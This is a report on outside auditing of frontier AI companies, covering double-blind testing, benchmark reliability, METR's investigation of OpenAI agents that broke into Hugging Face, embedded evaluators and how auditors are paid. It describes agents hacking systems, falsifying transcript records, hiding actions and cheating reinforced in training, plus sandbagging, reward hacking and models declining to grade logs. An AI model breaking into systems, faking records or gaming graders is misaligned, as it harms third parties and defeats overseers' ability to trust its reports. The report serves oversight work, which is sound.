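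Double-blind tests could also conflict with other parts of a good audit. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to be free to follow leads, but inside an enclave the company has to approve any new code. Brundage and colleagues also want the company to be able to respond to the auditors' findings. Google could not easily dispute AVERI's grades, or fix a weakness AVERI found, without seeing at least some of the questions and answers. AVERI could reveal a few examples, but those questions might not stay secret for later tests.

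The same idea could apply to other company secrets. *Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency* uses "structured transparency" for the aim of letting people put sensitive information to good use without also exposing it to misuse. Carly Tryens of AVERI calls it a "middle ground between 'share everything' and 'share nothing'". For example, an auditor might run a program over ten million of Larkspur's customer conversations and learn only the number in which a user asked for help with hacking and got it. But someone has to know in advance what to look for, as with zero-knowledge proofs.

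#### Was it an audit?

The Gemini test is consistent with AVERI's plan to leave audits to other organisations. By the founding paper's definitions, it was a third-party assessment and not an audit, because AVERI did not set out to verify Google's safety claims or judge its practices against a standard. Even MINT Research, which explained the method and its limits carefully, called it a "double-blind audit".

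AVERI also built little of the system. The enclave and model were Google's, PySyft came from OpenMined, and the questions came from MLCommons. AVERI handled the questions, graded the answers and examined the arrangement on the evaluator's behalf. OpenMined says scrutiny by AVERI and the Singapore institute made the system stronger. This is useful work for a think tank, but it gives AVERI a stake in the method's reputation, so AVERI won't be an entirely neutral judge of whether an audit firm was right to rely on a double-blind test.

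The evaluators' standard AEF-1 was also a joint effort. It has more than seven authors, including George Balston of AVERI, according to the references in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026).

### BenchRisk: how reliable is the benchmark?

An auditor who reports a benchmark score, or relies on a company's own score, needs to know whether the benchmark supports the conclusions people will draw from it. *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes* (McGregor, Lu et al., 2025) sets out a method for judging this. Sean McGregor led the work, with ten co-authors from outside AVERI.

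They borrowed their approach from engineers who study how machines fail. They reviewed the public documents of 26 well-known benchmarks and collected 57 "failure modes", or ways a benchmark could mislead someone making a real decision. They also listed 196 measures that would make these failures less likely or less serious.

BenchRisk gives each failure mode a severity between 0 and 1. It starts by assuming the failure is certain, a likelihood of 1. Risk is severity multiplied by likelihood, and a benchmark earns points by reducing that risk.

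For example, if developers can take a test as often as they like, they can keep adjusting a model until it passes. BenchRisk gives this problem a severity of 0.8 and an initial likelihood of 1, so the initial risk is 0.8. AILuminate limits testing on demand, which the scorers judged to reduce the likelihood by 70%, to 0.3. The remaining risk is 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24, so AILuminate earns 0.56 points. WinoGrande, a public test of common-sense reasoning, has no such limit and earns no points. When a benchmark takes several measures against the same problem, their effects multiply, so two measures that each halve the likelihood reduce it to a quarter.

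BenchRisk adds up a benchmark's points in each of five dimensions and converts each total to a scale from 0 to 100, where 100 means the benchmark has dealt with every known risk. Correctness concerns bias in the results, consistency concerns random variation, and comprehensiveness concerns how much of its subject the benchmark covers. Intelligibility concerns whether users will understand the results, and longevity concerns how long the benchmark stays useful. The scores below cover the three benchmarks with the highest averages and some of the best-known ones.

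| Benchmark | Longevity | Correctness | Comprehensiveness | Consistency | Intelligibility | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AILuminate | 75 | 77 | 51 | 81 | 86 | 74 |
| ARC-AGI (private version) | 52 | 76 | 44 | 62 | 69 | 61 |
| WinoGrande | 4 | 68 | 33 | 86 | 65 | 51 |
| GPQA | 5 | 70 | 42 | 36 | 60 | 43 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 11 | 41 | 52 | 37 | 61 | 40 |
| MMLU | 11 | 36 | 50 | 62 | 39 | 40 |
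| RealToxicityPrompts | 0 | 12 | 59 | 20 | 35 | 25 |

Longevity was by far the most common weakness. Apart from AILuminate and the private version of ARC-AGI, no benchmark scored above 28, and six scored zero. McGregor and colleagues attribute this to academic practice rather than carelessness. Most of the benchmarks came from academics, who publish their questions so that other researchers can repeat the work, but published questions can end up in training data. A good scientific benchmark can therefore be a poor basis for deciding whether a model is safe to use. Double-blind testing is one way to make a benchmark last longer, because the evaluator can use the questions without giving them to the company.

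Sixteen of the 26 benchmarks also had no safeguard against defining a task too broadly for any set of questions to cover. Some used questions that language models had written, or might have written, which could favour or penalise particular models in ways that are hard to predict. AILuminate was among those that deliberately used model-written questions, despite its high score for correctness.

#### How reliable is BenchRisk?

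The scores depend on human judgement at almost every step. Experts estimated the severity of each failure and the effect of each countermeasure, so an average of 74 does not mean that a benchmark is right 74% of the time. To see how consistently people applied the method, five authors separately scored BBQ, a test of social bias. They all agreed on 117 of the 196 countermeasures. Their kappa, a measure of agreement that corrects for chance, was 0.53, where 1 is perfect agreement. Researchers usually call that level "moderate". The published scores should be somewhat more reliable, because two reviewers discussed each one until they agreed.

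There is also little evidence yet that BenchRisk scores predict which benchmarks will stay useful. McGregor and colleagues looked at how quickly models improved on seven benchmarks. Progress was slowest on the private version of ARC-AGI, which had the highest longevity score, but they rightly say that seven is far too few to support a conclusion.

AILuminate's first place calls for some caution too, because AILuminate and BenchRisk share at least one author. McGregor also helps lead a workstream listed on *AI Risk & Reliability*, the page of the MLCommons group behind AILuminate. AILuminate would probably have done well anyway, because its makers designed it to inform business decisions, which BenchRisk rewards. But AVERI then used AILuminate's questions in the Gemini test, so someone with no ties to either project would be a better judge of them.

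BenchRisk's maintainers plan to let benchmark authors score themselves without providing evidence, which is strange for a tool that AVERI wants to use in audits. They argue that the authors know their benchmarks best, and that a statement in a research paper is no stronger evidence than a direct answer to BenchRisk's questions. This may be good enough for academics with little to gain, but not for an AI company scoring the private tests it uses to justify a release. Brundage wants auditors to do that scoring, and they would have to check what the company told them. If Larkspur said that the team training its chatbot had never seen the test questions, the auditor could check who had opened the files before giving the test any credit for longevity.

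## How close have real outside reviews come?

AVERI has tested one small model and graded other people's benchmarks. METR, the nonprofit evaluator, has examined AI companies more closely, so its work better shows what a deep audit would involve. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues described AAL-1, the lowest of their four assurance levels, as "the peak of current practices in AI" and included one of METR's reviews among their examples.

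### Checking a company's own argument

In 2025, Anthropic wrote a pilot report on the risk of sabotage by its models, mainly Claude Opus 4. The worry was that a model with access to important systems might quietly work against the people using it and help cause a catastrophe. Anthropic argued that this risk was very low, and METR reviewed the argument.

Anthropic gave METR unredacted internal documents, answered its questions in writing and let it interview key employees. METR had already measured the "time horizons" of several Claude models for other reasons. A time horizon is roughly the length of software task a model can complete, judged by the time a skilled person would need. In the review, however, METR mostly assessed whether Anthropic's evidence supported its conclusion. METR tried to point out wherever its view depended on something readers could not see. It agreed that the risk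 was very low, although it doubted parts of the reasoning.

METR's review of Anthropic drew on a few documents, written statements and conversations with key people, which is about what AAL-1 calls for. If Anthropic was honest, the review gave outsiders much better grounds for believing it, but METR had no way of finding a document that nobody mentioned. It was also a fairly easy case, because a verdict of "very low" risk does the company no harm. A reviewer who wanted to report "fairly high" risk a week before a launch would test the arrangement's independence much better.

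METR has since reviewed other Anthropic reports in the same way. Its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* covers part of a February 2026 risk report. For that review, METR had a version of the report that included five passages Anthropic had cut from the public one, a draft of Anthropic's internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. Seeing the cut passages is a modest kind of access, but it lets a reviewer judge whether a company has removed a trade secret or something embarrassing, which ordinary readers can't do.

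### The OpenAI and Hugging Face investigation

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that AI agents it was testing on a cybersecurity benchmark had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR responded by urging companies to log such incidents and let outsiders investigate the causes of the worst ones, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. METR published that proposal on 28 July and by the next day had an agreement with OpenAI to investigate the Hugging Face incident.

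METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) came out on 26 August. The investigation is probably the best documented case so far of outsiders working inside a frontier AI company, because METR described its methods and limitations at length. The three investigators were Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit.

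#### What METR could see

OpenAI first invited the team for two days. After METR pointed out gaps in the evidence, OpenAI invited it back for two more two-day visits. On the first two visits, the team worked with about 285 transcripts, which are records of everything an agent did and wrote. OpenAI had picked these by searching for signs of the break-in. For the last visit, OpenAI ran a simpler and broader search that produced 1,196 transcripts, including some from the earlier set. In total, METR had about 1,300 transcripts, all with the agents' full written reasoning, and a separate store of more than 70,000 messages and files from the agents. It also spoke to nine OpenAI researchers in some depth.

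If METR had stopped after the two planned days, it would have based its report on less than a quarter of those transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by looking for what it already thought was relevant. METR deserves credit for saying in its drafts what was missing, and OpenAI for supplying it.

METR then checked how complete the larger set was. It took 100 random messages from the store and tried to find where in the transcripts an agent had written each one. It estimated that the agents in its set had produced well over 95% of the messages, and that the transcripts covered a bit over 90% of this activity. This is a clever way to address the problem that auditors can't tell what they haven't been given. But the check is only as reliable as the message store, and OpenAI supplied both the store and the transcripts.

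METR could not run the internal research model whose copies made up about 95% of the agents involved. OpenAI said that it had deactivated and encrypted this model after the incident, and that its own researchers could not use it either. METR also couldn't search OpenAI's systems directly and had to ask for data. It found small false entries in roughly 7% of the transcripts, so it had to worry about the AI agents falsifying records as well as people at the company, who are the usual concern in a financial audit.

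#### What was out of scope

METR and OpenAI agreed on seven questions: which models took part, what instructions they had, what happened in what order, how the agents reasoned, whether they hid anything, whether they worked together, and whether the benchmark had contributed. The first six resemble questions in METR's proposal, and OpenAI asked for the seventh. METR found a problem with the benchmark. Its makers estimated that about 30–40% of its targets could not be attacked in the way the instructions required, which left many agents with an impossible task.

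Three questions from METR's proposal were missing:

- Was this part of a wider pattern?
- Would the agents have done something worse in other circumstances?
- How did the behaviour arise in training, and how could OpenAI correct it?

The agreement also excluded how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, how far the break-in went, and the quality of OpenAI's own investigation and planned fixes. OpenAI also set the period the review covered, 26 June to 13 July. Yet it had told the Black Hat security conference that related behaviour had occurred in training since May and that there was trouble in its own infrastructure after 13 July.

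Training is the most serious omission. On the day METR published, OpenAI released its own account, which METR had not seen. According to MINT Research, OpenAI reported rising rates of complex cheating during a training run that had contributed to the main model, and wrote that the behaviour "was subsequently reinforced". OpenAI deserves credit for publishing this. Outsiders now have an independent account of what happened in July, but they still have to rely on the company's explanation of why it happened.

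Neither this nor AVERI's Gemini test was a frontier AI audit in the founding paper's sense. METR's review of Anthropic's sabotage report was more modest but came closer, because METR was checking a claim Anthropic had made.

#### Redactions, credits and goodwill

OpenAI had the right to remove any non-public information from the report. In return, METR could describe the scope and terms of its work and say at the top whether OpenAI had cut anything important to METR's conclusions. METR wrote that OpenAI had cut no such information, except where marked in the report. One marked cut concerned how OpenAI had trained and used the main model. METR's private report to OpenAI quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI allowed only 30 in the public version, so METR paraphrased some of the others.

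Other auditors should copy that opening statement. Readers learn from it whether the confidential information matters without learning the information itself, and a company would find such a statement awkward to forbid. Readers still have to trust METR's judgement of what is important.

METR took no payment, in line with its usual policy, but it accepted free use of OpenAI's models for the analysis and estimated that it used about $400,000 worth. As Stan (2026) pointed out in *California is deciding who may verify AI*, OpenAI in effect supplied the means for an inquiry into its own agents. This is less troubling than a fee, because METR could not spend the credits on anything else. But three people could not have got through the material without them, and a company that disliked where an inquiry was heading could have been slower to raise the usage limits.

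METR itself described a subtler pressure. Its staff knew that a harsh report might discourage AI companies from inviting outsiders in after the next incident. They wrote that this had affected their judgement calls in drafting, editing and redacting, although they stood by their substantive conclusions. An auditor with a legal right of access would not have to worry about being invited back.

### Can auditors trust AI tools?

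METR needed so much computing because many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens (fragments of words), far more than three people could read. The team delegated most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, which often managed further agents. OpenAI raised the team's limit from 40 million tokens a minute to 180 million and finally to 400 million. The agents wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis, too much to check properly.

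METR often found the agents unreliable. One missed a large amount of data when preparing a draft chart. Another reported nonexistent differences between two datasets. METR didn't notice some of these errors for a while and expects there are others it never found. The model also tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent it was reading about, so it tended to describe deceptive conduct too favorably. METR thought that a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of the mistakes, but that humans alone could not have done the job in the time available.

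GPT-5.6 Sol also had a possible conflict of interest, because it was one of the models under investigation and accounted for about 5% of the agents. METR saw no sign that the model had lied in its analysis, but was not confident that it would have noticed.

Hall and Thompson (2026), in *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, measured how often AI auditors make mistakes. They asked several models to find the misbehaviour that human reviewers had labelled in logs from METR's earlier tests. At a false-alarm rate of 5% on logs without misbehaviour, the best models caught nearly all the "reward hacking", in which an agent cheats on the scoring of its task, and about 80% of the sandbagging, in which a model hides what it can do.

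Even with those error rates, most of an AI auditor's flags can be false alarms when misbehaviour is rare. Suppose that Larkspur, the invented company from earlier examples, has 100,000 agent logs, of which 1,000 contain sandbagging. The auditor would catch 800 of these and miss 200. It would also flag 5% of the other 99,000 logs, which is 4,950 false alarms. Somebody would have to read all 5,750 flagged logs, and only about one in seven would contain sandbagging.

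Hall and Thompson concluded that the models they tested were not good enough where auditors must catch nearly every case, but very useful for estimating how common a problem is. The auditor can estimate the share of guilty logs without knowing which ones are guilty. If it flags 5.75% of Larkspur's logs, and would flag 5% of innocent logs and 80% of guilty ones, the guilty share is (5.75 − 5) ÷ (80 − 5), or 1%.

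If the real false alarm rate on Larkspur's logs were 6% and the auditor still assumed 5%, the same calculation would give about 2.3%, more than double the true figure. This could happen because error rates measured on one set of logs may not hold for another company's agents. The sandbagging in the test was also mostly artificial, since researchers had told the models to sandbag and then removed the instructions from the record.

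Using a different company's model for the analysis would reduce the risk that a model would conceal problems in related models, though Hall and Thompson have only begun to study whether that risk is real. But OpenAI is unlikely to want to send its models' raw reasoning to Anthropic or Google. It might accept an open-weight model running on its own machines, or a rival's model in a secure enclave like the one AVERI used with Gemini.

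The auditor also needs a model that will do the work. Two of Anthropic's models, Fable 5 and Opus 5, refused to grade the logs in Hall and Thompson's test, at least with the instructions METR had originally used. METR had a similar problem at OpenAI, where cybersecurity safety filters interfered with its work until the company switched them off. For now, an auditor investigating a cyber incident may need the company's help to read the evidence.

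### Looking inside the training run

Apollo Research, another evaluator, had already proposed a way to answer the question METR's agreement left out. In *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments*, published in July 2026, it argued that outsiders should examine how a company trained a model as well as the finished model. It focused mainly on post-training, the stage in which a developer uses examples and rewards to shape the behaviour of a model that has already learned from a huge amount of text.

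Most evaluators test the last checkpoint, the saved version the company is about to release. Apollo fears this is too late to catch scheming, in which a model secretly pursues goals its developer did not intend. A tendency to scheme might be obvious halfway through training, when the model still writes openly about it. Further training could then remove the tendency or just its visible signs, and evaluators can't easily tell which from a test at the end.

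According to MINT Research, Apollo described three levels of access. In a checkpoint evaluation, the assessor only tests models saved at intermediate stages of training. In a data evaluation, the assessor also examines the example texts, the practice tasks, the reward rules and what the model did in training. A process review covers the developer's decisions, including every change it made during the run, what it had noticed beforehand and how it reacted.

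Process reviews could find problems that tests would miss. Imagine that Larkspur's engineers notice a model writing about how to fool its grader. They train it on some examples of more honest reasoning, and the remarks disappear. A few weeks later they see something similar and do the same. Each correction is sensible, but after ten of them Larkspur may have taught the model to stop writing such things down, without anyone having decided to do so. An assessor who saw all ten corrections together would be much more likely to recognise this than an engineer who made one of them.

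Apollo has tried the lightest version. Its researchers took saved versions of OpenAI's o3 from a training run that included no safety training, and taught them that the grader rewarded something different from what the developer wanted. In one scenario about breaking a promise, a late version chose what the grader rewarded 87% of the time, compared with 40% for an earlier one. So versions from the same run can behave very differently. But the problem grew during training, so a test near the end would have found it. Apollo worries most about a tendency that peaks and then can no longer be seen, and this kind of test has not yet produced an example of that.

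Such an assessment would probably have helped after the Hugging Face incident, because an assessor could have checked OpenAI's account of the training run against the data. Michael Chen, an AI adviser in the California governor's emergency services office, called for a "third-party deep dive" on this subject after the two reports came out. It is less clear that an assessor would have caught the problem beforehand. OpenAI found the rising rates of cheating by looking back with methods it had improved after the incident, and an outsider in May would not have had those methods.

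Apollo argues that assessments need not delay a release, because assessors can work while training continues. Secrecy is a bigger obstacle, since post-training data and methods are among the things an AI company least wants a competitor to learn. Apollo suggests starting with an outdated training run, or with the data between two neighbouring checkpoints that behave differently. It admits that companies won't buy these assessments as help with debugging, because their own engineers can better fix the faults they already know about. Apollo plans to carry out such assessments itself, so it has an interest in the idea, but its argument doesn't depend on that interest.

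Companies do some of this internally. Anthropic, for instance, checks its practice tasks before training, but according to MINT Research it has not measured how well the checks work, and they "did not catch every problematic environment in time". That admission is useful, and an outside assessor could measure how many problematic environments the checks miss.

### Evaluators with a desk at the company

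By the autumn, the discussion had moved from having evaluators visit companies to giving them permanent positions inside. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argued that testing a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, because its causes arose much earlier in development. Such testing also can't catch risks from models that only a company's staff use, or weaknesses in how the company monitors them, so an evaluator who arrives shortly before a release would miss most of these problems.

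The most prominent offer came from Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic. In September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that the industry should slow the improvement of AI models, partly because of the Hugging Face incident. To confirm that companies were slowing down, he proposed that each of them give a team of outside evaluators ongoing access much like an employee's. The team would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess both its models and how it trained them. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for the other companies.

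Under the terms Krywko set out, the evaluators would have access comparable to that of Anthropic's own risk teams and the right to publish what they found. Anthropic could redact security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary material, but could not remove a finding just because it was unfavourable.

#### The objections

Maurice Chiodo, the Cambridge mathematician who audits AI companies, called Amodei's view of the task "extremely naive" and argued that auditors mainly need access to people. Anthropic has a fair answer to the point about access. Its *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) promised to let evaluators speak directly to employees, observe models during training and follow the decisions about them.

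More time with the staff also makes Chiodo's worry about friendly auditors more serious. Lilian Edwards, an emeritus professor of law at Newcastle University, told Krywko that the arrangement was "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Even without bribery, an evaluator might accept an explanation from a colleague that she would have questioned from a stranger.

A company can reduce the danger, but it would be hard to remove it entirely while keeping the access. The AI Evaluator Forum wanted each company to bring in several evaluation organisations and let them say publicly where they disagree with one another and with the company's staff. One team might become too lenient without noticing, but three are less likely to do so in the same way. The forum's open letter also called for evaluators to have full editorial control and to disclose what access they had and on what terms. Rotating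 the evaluators regularly would help too, although each new team would need time to learn how the company works.

Some redaction is necessary, since nobody should publish instructions for getting around a model's safeguards. Chiodo therefore went too far in saying that a company which reserves the right to hold things back in its first proposal has "already lost the game in terms of safety". Edwards made the better point that what to redact will be "a political and commercial question, not a technical one". Anthropic's promise not to cut unfavourable findings doesn't settle this, because a finding can be both unfavourable and proprietary. For example, a finding that a company trained a model in a risky way could include proprietary details of the training. In its work at OpenAI, METR was at least able to tell readers that a cut concerned training. Anthropic's evaluators should insist on the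 same right, and preferably also on an outside arbitrator, which Brundage and colleagues propose for audits.

#### What has happened since

On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started giving a METR team employee-like access and that METR would publish its risk assessments. Anthropic was also working with SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and with the consulting firm Accenture. It was in early talks with several others, including Hugging Face.

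The Accenture deal is the largest, with each company expecting to invest at least $1 billion over five years. It is also the least consistent with the forum's letter, published the same day. The signatories wanted evaluators to have no other significant commercial business with the company they evaluate. Accenture makes its money helping businesses and governments adopt AI, so it may struggle to meet that condition with any leading developer. Anthropic's own requirements included independence and ruled out evaluators who hold shares in the company. Anthropic also conceded in September that there were no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report.

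A week after Anthropic's update, Aswad (2026), in *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*, questioned whether the company's approach would create meaningful oversight. Outsiders can't answer that until the evaluators have published something Anthropic would have preferred to keep quiet, or have had enough time to find it. Giving evaluators access is only a start, as the title of Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) suggests.

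Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) described success more concretely. Apollo wants developers to state their safety claims explicitly so that evaluators can verify or refute them in public. It warned that embedded evaluations might achieve little if evaluators lacked access or resources, or if a company ignored their findings when making important decisions. An embedded evaluator who checked explicit claims would do much the same job as an auditor in AVERI's sense. If the developer made no such claims, a favorable report on a generally careful company could be accurate but give the public very little information.

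Deep access also creates a security risk. METR disclosed that earlier in the year attackers had stolen one of its keys for using public AI models and later probed its publicly accessible systems. It believed they got nothing sensitive. But an organisation with inside access to both OpenAI and Anthropic is an attractive target, and it will need much better defences than a research nonprofit normally has.

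OpenAI has moved more cautiously. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September to match Anthropic's offer. In November, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, including METR, Apollo Research and Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of AI models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors and the planned investigations, but judged that the agreements fell short of the employee-level access Altman had promised. He hoped they would be a first step. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposed a legal requirement for embedded evaluators, which would take the decision away from chief executives.

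### Did anyone reach AAL-2 in 2026?

In January, Brundage and colleagues expected AAL-2 audits to become possible in early to mid-2026. Two pieces of work by METR come closest.

| | What AAL-2 calls for | METR at OpenAI, July–August | METR at Anthropic, from October |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Time** | Months, at least | Six days on site | Under two months by early December |
| **Access** | Important systems, samples of logs and training data, computing records, staff | Full logs for one incident and nine researchers, but no training data and no use of the main model | "Employee-like" |
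| **Scope** | Policy and practice across the areas examined | Seven questions about one incident | Safety practices, commitments, incidents and training |
| **Result** | A conclusion with moderate assurance | Preliminary answers, with agreed redactions | METR is to publish its risk assessments |

In October, METR also reported gaps in the system OpenAI was using in July to monitor its own AI agents (*Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*, 2026).

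None of these reviews is a complete AAL-2 audit. The August investigation went well beyond AAL-1 in one respect: METR could read the agents' raw reasoning in bulk and test whether the records were complete. But it was much too short and too narrow to support conclusions about OpenAI as a whole. The work at Anthropic, as described, has the right scope, but it started too late to reach even the minimum duration by early December. AAL-2 also calls for accredited evaluators, and it is hard to accredit anyone without agreed standards.

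The January estimate was about right on what would be possible but too optimistic about what would be done. OpenAI gave outsiders sensitive logs and time with busy researchers within days of agreeing to do so, and this required no new technology. METR was limited by time and by what it had permission to ask about.

The team at Anthropic has the best chance of completing the first AAL-2 audit, perhaps in 2027. It would need to see how Anthropic divides its computing power among its projects. None of METR's published reviews has covered this in the way AAL-2 requires. Anthropic said in its October update that it can't publish some information, such as computing and training information, and offered evaluators deep access instead. Whether METR receives the computing records will be a good early sign of what "employee-like" access means.

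## Who pays for AVERI, and who should pay and check the auditors?

METR did not charge OpenAI for its investigation, and AVERI did not charge Google for the Gemini test. Both still have staff to pay, and AVERI's money comes from donors. At AVERI's launch, Kahn reported a two-year budget of $13 million, which is about $460,000 a year for each of 14 staff, including costs other than pay. That is a lot for a think tank, but AVERI has to compete with AI companies for some of its engineers. The $7.5 million it had raised by then would have funded all 14 for about 14 months, or the seven people AVERI started with for longer.

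Brundage named eight donors in the launch post: Halcyon Futures, Fathom, Coefficient Giving, the Good Forever Foundation, Sympatico Ventures, the AI Underwriting Company (AIUC), Craig Falls, and Geoff Ralston, a former president of the start-up investor Y Combinator. Several current and former employees of frontier AI companies also gave money. No donor supplied more than half of the total, but Brundage didn't give amounts, so one donor could have supplied nearly half.

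AVERI refuses cash from frontier AI companies and, according to MINT Research, from their executives. By January, Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Thinking Machines Lab had offered AVERI free use of their models through API credits, and Microsoft had joined them by August.

### Could the donors influence AVERI?

AIUC has the clearest commercial interest. It insures AI systems and writes standards for them, and two of its staff co-wrote AVERI's founding paper. Brundage told Kahn that AIUC gave money because it sees the value of audits in "checking compliance with the standards that they're writing". If more companies want audits, AIUC's standards become more valuable. AVERI already recommends insurance as a way to spread auditing, and it may one day have to judge whether AIUC's standards are good enough. This does not show that AIUC has influenced AVERI's work, but AVERI should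 mention the donation whenever it recommends insurance or judges those standards.

Fathom is a nonprofit, but it campaigns for a market in AI assurance. Fathom's *Congressional Briefing* describes a session on the subject that its working group held for congressional staff and officials in December 2025, a month before AVERI's launch. Most of the other donors presumably want more auditing too, and this shared aim is probably a bigger risk to AVERI's judgement than any single donor. If AVERI's research suggested that audits of AI companies were a waste of money, it would have to tell people who had funded it to make audits universal.

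The employee donors are harder to assess. Brundage told Kahn that they "know where the bodies are buried" and want more accountability. They may also own shares in their employers, which would give them a reason to want gentle treatment for their own company and perhaps harsh treatment for its rivals. AVERI's ban on executives' money does not remove this conflict of interest, because an early engineer can own more of a company than an executive who joined last year. Outsiders cannot check for such conflicts because the launch post leaves out the employees' names, presumably to protect them. AVERI could publish the total it received from each company's staff without identifying anyone.

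The credits are the closest thing AVERI has to company money, and they can be worth a lot. METR's credits at OpenAI, for example, were worth $400,000. Because AVERI has six suppliers, it would not lose all its AI tools if it annoyed one of them. But it might lose the access it would need to test that company's models.

These conflicts matter less than an auditor's would, because AVERI does not issue verdicts about companies for customers to rely on. An audit firm would issue such verdicts, and the company it was judging would normally pay it.

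### How a fee can bend a verdict

In the auditee-pays model, a company chooses its auditor and pays it. Under AEF-1, the evaluators' standard, the payment must not depend on the results. That rules out a bonus for a favourable verdict, but Brundage and colleagues don't think it is enough, because the auditor may still want the next contract.

Suppose Larkspur, the invented AI company, pays $1 million for an audit whatever the auditors conclude. The auditors discover that its head of safety approved three releases before the final test results arrived. They could defend calling this either a serious failure of governance or a problem with paperwork. Even if nobody at Larkspur threatens them, the milder description starts to seem more reasonable because they know the company will choose an auditor again next year.

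Letting companies choose their auditors can also lower standards even if no auditor changes a judgement to please a client. Three equally honest firms might review the same ten borderline releases and object to one, three and five of them respectively. If every company hires the most lenient firm, auditors will object to one borderline release in ten instead of an average of three. The stricter firms will then lose business or relax their standards. Brundage and colleagues fear that audits could turn into "rubber stamping", which they say happened in financial auditing before the 2008 crisis. They want standard contracts for AI audits, partly to make it harder for companies to shop around for a favourable auditor.

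Other professions also limit how much of a firm's income can come from one client, typically to 10% or 15% of its annual fees. Such a limit is difficult to meet with so few clients. A firm that audited only the six companies in the White House accord and charged them equally would get almost 17% of its income from each. Brundage and colleagues suggest that AI may need a higher limit, or that auditors could take on other kinds of work.

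A higher limit would permit the dependence without reducing it. Other work would reduce it, but relying on it favours big accounting firms over specialists, and a firm's size offers limited protection. Arthur Andersen had so many clients that Enron's fees would probably have passed a 10% test, yet the people who worked on the Enron account still had a great deal to lose. This is a good reason for the founding paper's other rule, that audit firms should keep audits strictly separate from consulting.

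Auditors could refuse payment, but METR did so at OpenAI and still worried about losing access to companies in future. When an evaluator works for free, its donors in effect pay for part of a rich company's safety testing. FAR.AI's *We are committed to transparency* explains that FAR.AI, a nonprofit that tests AI safeguards, charges for its services to avoid subsidising private companies, and gives discounts to nonprofits and public bodies. Donations are also too small and unpredictable to support a large auditing system, as Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* pointed out.

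### Other ways to pay

Brundage and colleagues list several alternatives without recommending one, because there is little evidence about how well any of them works. The table compares these alternatives with the two proposals made later in 2026.

| Arrangement | Attraction | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Insurers pay | An insurer loses money if it underestimates a risk | It has little reason to pay for checks on harms its policies exclude |
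| A regulator pays from a fund | The company does not control the auditor's income | Politicians can put pressure on the regulator |
| Business customers in high-risk sectors pay | They rely on the results | Each would prefer another customer to pay, and none uses the company's internal models |
| The industry pays a levy | A small levy could pay for many audits | If an industry body runs the fund, the companies still choose their auditors collectively |
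| Companies "pay but not select" (Brundage) | It removes the reward for being lenient | Somebody else has to choose |
| A federal clearinghouse assigns auditors (Federation of American Scientists) | It combines a chooser, a source of money and accreditation | Companies can decline to join |

Insurers seem like good candidates to pay for audits because they want accurate results more than favorable ones. But Brundage and colleagues expect insurance to be most useful for ordinary losses from the use of AI, and much less useful for the deeply uncertain risks of developing frontier models. An insurer might pay to find out how often Larkspur's agent deletes customers' files. It would have less reason to pay for an investigation of whether a future model could escape human control, because it might not cover the damage or be able to pay for it.

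A levy would suit those larger risks better, and a small one would raise enough to pay for audits. If Larkspur had revenue of $20 billion a year, a levy of 0.1% would raise $20 million, enough for up to 20 audits at the founding paper's lowest estimate for AAL-2. A company with revenue of $500 million would pay $500,000, roughly the price of one AAL-1 audit.

Auditors' independence might depend on who controls the money. Tech Policy Press published a proposal for a common AI Assessment Fund. The industry-supported Frontier Model Forum would start the fund by convening its founding members and supplying the first money. This would stop any one company from rewarding its own auditor. But competing companies can still share a preference for undemanding audits, and they would run the Forum. They would also have to cooperate without breaking competition law.

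Brundage has also proposed pooled industry funding, along with a rule that "auditees can pay but not select", according to MINT Research. The rule addresses the right problem, since all the harm in the example of the three honest firms came from letting companies choose their auditors, not from having them pay. But it leaves open who would choose instead. A company would also want some right to object, for instance to an auditor who had recently worked for a competitor, but an unlimited right would amount to choosing. One solution would be to let the company reject one candidate without giving a reason and make it justify any further objection to a neutral person.

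The Federation of American Scientists proposed an Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse that would accredit audit firms against minimum standards, assign them to audits, and use industry fees to help new firms enter the market. The federal government would oversee the clearinghouse directly.

Paying the fees would be voluntary, which makes the proposal easier for the industry to accept but lets the least careful companies stay out. A company that disliked its assigned auditor might also leave. Congress could make membership compulsory, or government departments could refuse to buy from companies outside the scheme.

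The Federation of American Scientists argues that recent Supreme Court decisions have weakened the independence and expertise of federal agencies, and that partisan influence over them has increased. It gives this as a reason to rely on private auditors under public supervision instead of direct government oversight. But an administration that wanted to punish an AI company could still pressure the clearinghouse to assign that company the harshest auditor available. Random assignment would make this harder if there were enough qualified firms to choose from.

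In January, Brundage and colleagues called for progress towards alternative payment models by the end of 2026. There have been proposals, but practice has moved in the opposite direction. The six companies in the White House accord promised to hire auditors, and the pledge, as Stan described it, doesn't stop them from choosing their own. Anthropic picked the evaluators it has brought inside. According to MINT Research, Brundage is most confident that any explicit policy would be better than drifting into reliance on auditees' money and weak standards. Changing course would still be fairly easy because so few audits are under way, but it will get harder once auditing firms have built their businesses around these contracts.

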